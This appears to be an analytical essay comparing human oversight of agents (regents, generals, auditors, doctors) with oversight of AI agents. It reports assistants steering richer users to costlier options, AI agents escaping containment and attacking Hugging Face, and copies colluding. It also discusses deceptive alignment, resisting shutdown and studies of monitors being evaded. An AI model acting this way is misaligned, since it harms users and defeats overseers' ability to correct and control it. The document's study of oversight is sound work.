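In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants that could look up facts about their user or read the user's email. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The assistants recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes, each from a fixed list of 200 options. Every user made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", so any difference in the recommendations came from what the assistant had learned about the user.

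Across 325,000 experiments, eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users. The effect was largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose recommendations to richer users cost $198 more for a flight and $284 a month more for insurance. On average, the flights that assistants recommended cost $85 more for richer users and $51 less for poorer users than when the assistants knew nothing about the user.

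An assistant that recommends a more expensive seat to a rich traveller is not always disloyal, since the traveller may well prefer it. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the price gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off. The clearer evidence is that some assistants took users' wealth into account even when asked for the cheapest option. One assistant found a $91 ticket when it knew nothing about the user. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the user had asked for the most affordable fare.

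The assistant gained nothing from the more expensive ticket, so the user suffered an agency loss without anyone collecting an agency rent. If a human assistant took commissions from the airline, an employer might correct this by changing how he was paid, but here there was no commission to remove. Hiding the users' financial details from the assistant did help, reducing the gap in flight prices from between $92 and $198 to almost nothing. But hiding employment information widened the gap in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see.

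### Whom the remedies bind

Most of the remedies proposed since July come from human institutions and put duties on the company, while only a few act directly on the AI system.

| Remedy | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers work inside the laboratory and publish findings | The company, by agreement |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company, voluntarily |
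| Illinois's audit requirement | Compulsory audits of AI developers | The company, by law |
| California's auditor registry | A register of AI auditors | The auditors |
| California's lawsuit | A court order and fines | The company, if the state wins |
| Agency law as a guide for engineers | Limits and a duty of loyalty built into software | The AI system |
| Monitoring and retraining | Software that watches agents, and training that rewards them for stopping | The AI system |

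Of the proposed remedies, embedding outside evaluators in AI companies has advanced furthest. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

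Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI's agreements with them fall short of what Altman promised, because they do not give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how any removals weaken its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

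Evaluators can advise and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most laboratories no outsider can stop anything. They want each company to name a person who answers for every important decision, and to give an outside supervisor the power to halt work. They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. They consider a power to stop work unproven until somebody has used or tested it. OpenAI had people who could have stopped the test on 27 June, but it also needed a rule about when they must. In August it introduced one for the most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

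President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies signed voluntarily and no court can enforce the accord, but it has had some effect. OpenAI cites it as a reason for admitting evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor will help only if it looks for the right things, and company auditors exposed only a tenth of the known frauds at large American firms.

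California's lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to fine each of the two defendants, the OpenAI foundation and its company, $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the order would matter far more than the fine.

METR has also proposed that independent researchers investigate incidents, much as crash investigators do in aviation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that the researchers would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question. A full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the company may have trained another model.

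OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It also reports that in a test based on the July incident, agents can be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that the stripped-down test conditions explain much of what happened in July.

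Courts can hold a company responsible for its software, as happened to Air Canada after its chatbot promised a customer a price the airline did not want to honour. Some legal scholars want to go further and apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to AI agents as it applies to human ones. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, disagree because they think incentives and penalties suit people but not software. They would instead use the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

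A travel company can sack an employee who exceeds their authority, but it can prevent an AI agent from exceeding its authority by controlling the interface through which the agent makes bookings. The airline's computer rejects any request outside the permitted list. This control is stronger than a threat of dismissal as long as the interface has no flaws that the agent can exploit. OpenAI's software server was a narrow interface of this kind, and the July agents found flaws in it that its makers had missed.

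Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have neglected the agent's duty of loyalty, which includes avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train models to observe it. Interfaces cannot enforce that duty, because an assistant that recommends the $601 seat is using the booking system as its designers intended. Developers could still test for loyalty before release by giving an assistant the same request from a rich user and a poor one and comparing the prices of the options it recommends.

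## Why some overseers succeeded and others failed

The eight cases differ in what the agent was better at, and also in who noticed when something went wrong.

| Case | The agent's advantage | What held the agent | How failures came to light | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child monarchs | Nearly everything, against the child | Rival nobles and councils | Openly, when a regent took the throne | No published rate for children. Domestic enemies deposed 16% of European monarchs where eldest sons inherited and 57% where brothers did |
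| United States armed forces | Force, military skill | Habits of obedience, other officers, budgets, dismissal | Public defiance, leaks, memoirs | No coup and no serious attempt. Nobody has measured subtler resistance |
| Soldiers who seize power | Force, speed | Doubt about who would win, rival forces | Within hours, often on the air | The Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945 |
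| Spy agencies | Information | Courts, budgets, inspectors, the press | Leaks first, then inspectors | Apparent errors in all 25 extra surveillance applications that an inspector could check, two of them material by the Justice Department's count |
| Doctors | Skill, information | Conscience, colleagues, licensing | Colleagues, relatives, death statistics | 28% of Zurich dentists recommended a needless filling |
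| Enron and OpenAI | Information | Prosecutors, investors, directors | Journalists, a short seller, other executives | About 10% of large American companies commit securities fraud in an average year |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Information, skill | Crash investigators, the airlines' own stake in safety | Two crashes | 346 deaths, in an industry with one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings |
| AI agents in 2026 | Speed, some skills | Staff who could switch them off | An alarm on OpenAI's own network, searches of old transcripts | Five known escapes at three companies. California alleges over 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone |

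In most of these cases, the principal did little of the overseeing. No child ruler restrained a regent, and few patients could have restrained a surgeon. Shareholders lose money when executives commit fraud, but they exposed only 3% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

### Conditions that held agents

Six conditions recur where overseers kept control:

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
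|---|---|---|
| A rival expert has a motive to expose failings | The Joint Chiefs told the Senate that MacArthur's plan was unsound | Nobody with authority asked other surgeons to judge the deaths in Bristol |
| The agent needs many others to cooperate before it can defect | Spanish officers in 1981 waited to see who would win | Niger's presidential guard needed only its own men to seize the president |
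| A layman can see the outcome | A crash leaves wreckage and a list of the dead | A patient cannot tell a needless filling from a useful one |
| The agent fears the sanction | American officers expected punishment during the Cold War, in Feaver's account | Boeing's early fines were tiny for a company of its size |
| Training instils norms | Most Zurich dentists gave honest advice that nobody was checking | Rome's Praetorian Guard learned to expect payment from new emperors |
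| The overseer survives a failure and learns from it | Crash investigations lead to safer aircraft | Edward V had no second chance to find a loyal protector |

A rival expert's motive matters as much as their skill. Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues at the same newspaper to move to a better job. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who kept quiet. Journalists have less access and training than auditors, yet they exposed 13% of the frauds and auditors only 10%. When the frauds are weighted by the size of fines and settlements, the journalists' share was 24%.

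Overseers can strengthen these motives after a failure. In October 2002, after Enron's collapse, a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. People were unusually suspicious of company accounts in those years, so the new rules may explain only part of these increases. Congress also promised new protection to employees who spoke up, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it had any effect.

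### Overseers who took the agent's word

Where control failed, the overseer often knew only what the agent had told it. The surveillance court read applications that the FBI had helped to write, and the FAA learned about MCAS from Boeing. Adding overseers helps little if they all read the same account. Suppose an engineer who examines an aircraft has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw. If five engineers examine it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. If they read only the manufacturer's report and the report omits the flaw, the chance is zero.

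Secrecy makes this worse because it excludes people who could check the agent's account against other sources. It can also silence people who already know the account is wrong, as it silenced Senator Wyden.

Some overseers can check the facts for themselves but share the agent's interests. Arthur Andersen is the famous example, though a single scandal cannot show how much the auditor's fees mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a common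 pool, and sent another agency to repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, when 59% actually were. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they presumably skipped some.

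The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more skilled auditors. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together.

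In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman but no replacement whom the staff would accept. Bank supervisors can also have powers that are hard to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They conclude that a regulator must use its powers as well as hold them. But closing a large bank can start the panic that the regulator wants to prevent, and a threatened sanction is not convincing if it would hurt the overseer as much as the agent.

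### How groups outperform individuals

Successful overseers were usually institutions that could call on people about as capable as the agent, and seldom weaker individuals acting alone. For example, English lords restrained regents, other generals answered MacArthur's arguments, and doctors judged other doctors.

An institution can also be more capable than the people in it. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), an admittedly incomplete survey by an organization that researches the future of AI, describes seven studies of groups, most of which appear to show groups outperforming individuals. In a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was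 usually not the one who had made it.

Larger groups did better at some tasks but not at others. Gordon found in 1924 that averaging more people's estimates of a weight gave a more accurate answer, because random errors tend to cancel out. But Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

The evidence is weaker for detecting deception, the task closest to an overseer's. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups whose members had worked together before were better at it than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found that newly formed groups were no better than individuals. A panel that meets for the first time after a scandal may therefore be little better than a single investigator at spotting lies.

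An overseer has to keep up with the agent, so a group of overseers must do more than beat its own average member. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024), a newer review, goes further than AI Impacts and reports many cases in which a group surpassed every one of its members.

Researchers disagree about how intelligent the members need to be. Anita Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments and attributed most of the difference between groups to their members' intelligence. If Bates and Gupta are right, good organisation can only partly make up for less intelligent members.

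Most of these experiments used puzzles, which leave out much of what makes real institutions capable. A board of directors without an engineer can hire one, and a court can call expert witnesses.

### Auditors and villagers in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested expert and lay oversight in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road. He told some villages before construction that government auditors would inspect the project, while in the others the chance of an audit was about 4%. In a separate test, villagers received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples from each road, and Olken compared their estimate of its cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

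On average, 24% of the money was missing. The promise of an audit cut this by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had no clear effect on the total missing. They reduced the amount missing from wages, but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of the spending. Olken's explanation is that each worker wanted his own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to fight over gravel. Missing wages may also have been easier to notice, because a worker knows what he earned, whereas Olken needed engineers to find out how much gravel was in the road.

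The auditors rarely found proof of a crime, and few officials were prosecuted. But the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials had to face their neighbours. Even so, almost 20% of the money went missing in villages that expected an audit, and officials there gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper that shares Olken's main title, reaches a different conclusion about the villagers. It finds that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced the missing money where no auditor was coming, but had no effect where one was. It suggests that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect an effective auditor to do it.

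If Gonzalez and colleagues are right, ordinary people can restrain an agent without expert help. But the capability gap in these villages was small. The people in charge of the roads were elected villagers whose main advantage over their neighbours was handling the money and receipts.

Harold Shipman's exposure is less of an exception than it looks. A victim's daughter caught him after the police had failed to, but she was a solicitor and he had forged a will, so she was the expert on wills.

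Capable overseers also fail. An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, and the auditors in Gujarat were qualified to measure pollution. When laymen can't see the outcome, an overseer seems to need people about as able as the agent, but those people also need their own information and a reason to use it.

### Failures missing from the record

All these comparisons depend on failures that somebody noticed. Suppose 10% of practitioners cheat in each of two professions, and overseers catch 90% of the cheats in one and 30% in the other. The recorded cheating rates will be 9% and 3%, so the profession with the worse overseers will appear to have a third as much cheating.

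*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates a detection rate close to 30% for corporate fraud. Even the number of known cases depends on the source. Between 2001 and 2014, the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors brought 220 securities class actions. One reason for the difference is that the SEC cannot afford to pursue every case.

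Scandals are also a biased sample. People study Enron, Bristol and the 737 MAX because something went badly wrong, but the features those cases share may be just as common where nothing did. For decades the FAA relied on manufacturers to check much of their own work while flying became far safer, and most successful operations begin with a patient taking a surgeon's word. Relying on the agent's account may still be dangerous, but scandals alone cannot show that. The experiments in Gujarat and Java are stronger evidence because the researchers chose at random who received the new oversight.

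Coup attempts are a biased sample too, because few officers try without a fair chance of winning. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares the 491 attempts since 1950 with more than 12,000 country-years. At least 95% of those country-years passed without an attempt, but nobody knows how often civilian control was the reason.

Minor failures were common in Java and Zurich, where researchers measured ordinary conduct rather than studying known scandals. But we can learn little about rare disasters from studies of this size, because a sample of 180 doctors would almost never include a murderer like Harold Shipman.

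Estimating the risk of a rare disaster takes a very long record. The United States has gone about 237 years under its Constitution without a coup. If the annual risk were constant, that record would rule out only an annual risk above about 1.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten years without a coup would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%.

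## Where the comparison with superhuman AI breaks down

Human overseers who kept control could usually call on somebody about as able as the agent. Overseers of a superhuman AI agent could not find such a person. Several other conditions that restrained human agents would also weaken, although overseers of an AI have some tools that no royal council or shareholder ever had.

### Other AIs as rival experts

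The obvious substitute for a rival human expert is another AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. One such procedure is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, much as the Joint Chiefs exposed the flaws in MacArthur's plan.

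This works best if the rivals make different mistakes. Suppose an AI auditor misses one violation in ten. Three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated would all miss only one in a thousand. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a fault that all three share, they will all miss at least one violation in twenty, and adding more auditors with the same fault would not bring the rate below that. Doctors who trained at the same hospital may share a blind spot too, but copies of an AI model share their entire training. Systems from different companies would differ more, though they learn from much of the same text.

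A rival expert also needs a reason to speak up, and an AI auditor's reasons depend on its training. Engels, Baek and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

### Plots among copies

A human plotter takes a risk with every person he approaches. Suppose each has a 10% chance of reporting him. He has a 35% chance of recruiting ten people undetected, but only a 0.5% chance of recruiting fifty. If the recruits were copies of a single mind and all made the same decision, his chance would be 90% whether he needed ten or fifty.

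The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fell between these extremes. Most of those that had spent hours on the message board joined in, but a few refused. Copies of a model can act differently because they receive different instructions and see different things.

The similarity between copies also helps the overseer. A developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, while a president can't learn much about one general's loyalty by testing another's. If training has made the model loyal, every copy starts out loyal. The overseer of many copies may therefore face fewer isolated betrayals than a president does, but a greater risk that all the copies betray the overseer at once.

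### What an AI has to lose

Dismissal and prison deter a manager because he wants to keep his salary and his freedom. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that replacing the person in charge has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. An owner can replace one AI system with another, but the prospect restrains the system only if it cares about being replaced.

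The threat of shutdown would influence a system that cared about being shut down, but the system would also have a reason to stop anyone from carrying out the threat, as General Tchiani reportedly had when the president of Niger planned to dismiss him. Bostrom has argued that a system with almost any goal would have this reason, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. A system indifferent to shutdown would be easier to switch off, but the threat would not deter it.

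Developers therefore rely mainly on the AI equivalent of professional norms. They have one advantage over a military academy, which is that they can adjust the system itself until it behaves as they want. But they can reward only the behaviour they observe, and a system might learn to behave well only when it expects someone to check. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called the most worrying version of this deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during testing but pursues others once it is in use. Officials in Han China faced the same difficulty with Wang Mang, who appeared loyal to the dynasty before he took the throne for himself.

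### Results that anyone can see

Overseers could still judge a superhuman AI by results that are physical, quick to appear and easy to count. If it designed aircraft, for example, it could not hide the wreckage of a crash. Overseers would have more trouble judging results that take decades to appear, or that they can see only through statistics the AI helps to produce.

Suppose a government asks an AI system to reduce deaths in hospital. The system could improve treatment, or it could arrange for dying patients to go home. Officials would probably notice this trick because hospital managers could have thought of it too. Rost is more concerned about an agent that understands better than anyone how a measure relates to what people want. Its overseers need a good measure to judge the agent, but they would have to understand that relationship as well as the agent does to know whether the measure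 is good.

Rost adds that a very capable agent might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. Central banks create a mild version of this problem, since a change in interest rates affects the whole economy. But economists can compare one country with another, which would be harder if a single AI system advised every country.

### Reviews at human speed

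If 1,200 AI agents each took one action a minute and a reviewer needed ten minutes to understand each action, reviewing everything would take 12,000 people working at the same time. People would have to review only a sample or leave most of the reviewing to other AI systems, and the second option brings back the problem of shared faults.

The alternative is to make the agent wait. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that what an agent knows and what it is allowed to do usually matter more than how intelligent it is. In his account, intelligence mostly saves an agent from trying bad ideas, but the good ones still take just as long to test.

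To see why waiting helps, suppose a project needs ten successful experiments, and every experiment takes a day whether or not it succeeds. A researcher who picks a useful experiment one time in ten needs about 100 days, while one who always picks well needs ten. If each successful experiment also requires five days for approval, the totals rise to 150 and 60 days, and the better researcher's advantage falls from 10 times as fast to 2.5 times.

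Luuk's simulation shows the same pattern. In a digital setting with quick tests, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Adding ten points where agents had to wait for authorisation cut this advantage to 2.8 times. Slow experiments mattered even more. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed about 95 times as long to finish.

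The model leaves out the escape routes that worry people most. Its agents choose from a fixed list of ideas and cannot bypass the authorisation points, whereas the July agents found flaws in the server meant to confine them. Delay also helps only if the reviewers can recognise a dangerous request. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest where everything happens inside computers, so he wants important actions to depend on something physical, such as a key or the approval of several people. He also expects companies to face commercial pressure to remove such steps.

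### Rost's argument from comparable minds

Rost argues that all theories of limiting power assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Political philosophers have seldom stated this assumption because it has always been true. To find out what depends on it, he takes six requirements from political theory and AI safety research and applies each to an existing institution. He then applies them to an imagined superintelligent system with authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve the system, and they must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on hostile goals.

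| Requirement | Human example | Problem with a superintelligent authority | What Rost thinks a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | A secret risk score that judges used in sentencing | Citizens cannot follow the reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability: the authority must explain itself and can face sanctions | Central banks | The checks weaken together | Technical progress |
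| Corrigibility: people can correct the authority or shut it down | Roman dictators, whose term lasted at most six months | Nobody has shown how to guarantee it | Technical progress |
| Non-domination: nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives | The European Commission | The capability gap itself confers such power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' right to object to proposed EU laws | Its success leads people to keep giving it more to do | Better institutions |
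| Resilience: the wider system survives if one part fails | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

The central bank is the most important example for the comparison with human overseers. Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. With a central bank, one of these checks can fail while the others still work. If the bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her. If they question her weakly, they can still read the bank's minutes and see whether inflation is on target.

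Each check works only if legislators, with help from their own economists, can judge the bank's work independently. Overseers of a far more capable agent could read its reasoning without following it and hear its testimony without knowing whether it was true. They could keep the power to remove the agent but not know when to use it, and removal would work only if the agent could not evade it. Rost therefore concludes that all three checks would fail together if the gap in ability were radical.

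Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may not understand a decision. Opacity means they lack access to the reasoning. In the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult risk scores from COMPAS, a tool whose developer kept its method secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that an expert could have understood if the developer had disclosed it. Incomprehensibility means people have full access to the reasoning and still cannot follow it. Better tools for examining AI systems could remove opacity, but they would not help with reasoning that no human can follow. Rost expects incomprehensibility from a superintelligence, because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose the advantage that led them to use it.

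On corrigibility, Rost considers four ways a superintelligent agent might accept correction. It might want to, but nobody knows how to ensure this. It might be built so that it cannot resist, but engineers have not achieved this for a system so capable. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be superintelligent. Or it might conclude for itself that accepting correction keeps people's trust and so helps it govern well. He leaves this last possibility open, though he suspects it may amount to the first.

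### How well Rost's argument holds up

Rost writes about an AI that governs, but most of the agents people worry about would be employees. A company does not owe the public a justification for every task it gives its software, so legitimacy matters less for these agents. Accountability matters just as much, because an employer also has to find out what the agent did, demand an explanation and decide how to respond.

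The line between a bounded gap and a radical one is vague. Rost sets no threshold of ability and instead treats a gap as radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. This makes it almost true by definition that the checks fail under a radical gap, but leaves open whether any real AI system will create one. The answer may differ by subject, since overseers might be unable to understand how a system designs proteins but easily follow how it keeps accounts.

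A related objection is that a theory built for democracies was bound to reject an authority cleverer than its citizens. Rost replies that existing institutions have mixed results when judged by his requirements. For example, central banks do well on accountability, and the sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This reply is reasonable, but it does not establish where the radical gap begins.

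Checks in human institutions are also less independent than the central bank example suggests. In the Carter Page case, the Justice Department's lawyers and the surveillance court both failed because they relied on the FBI's account, even though the FBI was no smarter than they were. An inspector caught the failure because he could read the files himself and understand them. If an AI were far more intelligent than its inspector, the inspector would not understand the files, even if he could still read all of them.

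The strongest objection is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. A mathematician can verify a proof she would never have thought of, and an engineer can test a bridge without following every step of its design. Rost partly accepts this. He thinks the most promising route to legitimacy is to judge an authority by its record, and he suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. That limit would exclude much of what people would want from a superhuman adviser, such as advice on a foreign policy whose results take thirty years to appear.

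### Advantages of overseeing software

Developers can put an AI system through the same situation a thousand times to see how often it misbehaves, whereas no royal council could rerun a regency to see how often the regent turned on the child. Developers can also change one detail at a time, as researchers did when they gave shopping assistants the same errand for rich and poor users. If a system behaves well in all of 30,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. The result also applies only to situations that resemble the trials, and a system that recognised a trial could behave differently outside it. A convincing opportunity to seize power may be especially hard to stage.

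Researchers can also look inside an AI system, whereas nobody could look inside Wang Mang's mind. According to Rost, their methods now work on commercial models but identify individual features without explaining whole decisions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, caution that some of the patterns inside these models may not correspond to any human concept. If so, some of what seems hidden may be impossible for people to understand even when they can see it. A partial reading could still be valuable if it revealed an intention to deceive.

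Developers who find a fault can retrain the system and replace every copy, whereas a human institution can dismiss a disloyal officer but cannot change his character. However, retraining that penalises only detected misbehaviour may teach the system to avoid detection. Developers also decide what the system can learn. Luuk recommends keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data and restricting what a system can look up later.

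An AI system has no property, vote or legal right to a hearing, and no soldiers are loyal to it. Its owner can switch it off without persuading a court. The owner is therefore in a much stronger position than a president who wants to dismiss a general. But OpenAI's directors also had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and they could not keep him out because the company depended on people who wanted him back. A business or an army that depended on an AI system might find shutting it down just as hard, even if the system did not resist. The owner's interests can also differ from the public's, so the owner's power over the system does not by itself protect everyone else.

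### Measuring oversight against the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the other side becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. In each game, every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings used the chess Elo system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

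The researchers then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player among six who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the opponent put in a program | 10.0% |
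| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

A judge could get half the debates right by tossing a coin, so the first figure is hardly better than the others. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The overseer then has an even chance against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. With an intermediate system halfway between them, each overseer has a 76% chance, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. Adding a third step lowers the total to 56%, because every step has to succeed. If the game favours neither side, adding the intermediate system lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

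More encouragingly, extra general ability helped overseers more than their opponents in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, so overseers should do better in these games if both sides improve at the same pace. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponents more, but the more capable models were no better at disguising the faults they planted. They succeeded more often because more of their faulty programs worked as intended.

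The games can show which kinds of oversight weaken quickly and which designs favour the overseer, but not the probability of controlling a real superhuman agent. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. All the players were models from 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about capability gaps larger than any between them. The overseers in the games also could not inspect or retrain their opponents, as a real developer can, or call in outside experts, as the more successful human overseers did.

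### Normal technology and social technology

Some critics think the whole question rests on a mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea and think that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A brilliant system can still lack power if, for example, it cannot spend money because it has no access to a bank account.

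*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On this view, people can control AI in many ways, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and narrow permissions, without needing it to share human goals. The guide also counts tools as part of human ability, and argues that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

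*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, cites the history of chess as a counterexample. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a program could beat the best program alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person no longer added anything. An overseer in that position would be part of the team in name only. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the computer's speed. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events, where much of the outcome is chance.

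So far, the evidence does not refute either prediction. The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that the models would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. The reply also cites a study in which GPT-4 usually beat people in debates when it could tailor its arguments to them. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so that study does not test whether AI could persuade people to do something that would harm them.

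The claim about external limits is more persuasive, as long as people maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The reply objects that the American armed forces already use AI widely, and that the Pentagon has sought unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. A system can also gain power without breaking any limit. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an interview in which Narayanan himself imagined chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions. The executives would keep formal authority while the AI gained much of the real authority.

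In a May newsletter post, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can work for very long periods with little or no help, but they still prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting what companies may release. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and accepts its economics but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary measures. Their reply is mostly about people who misuse AI, so it does little to settle whether an AI agent might turn against its own principal.

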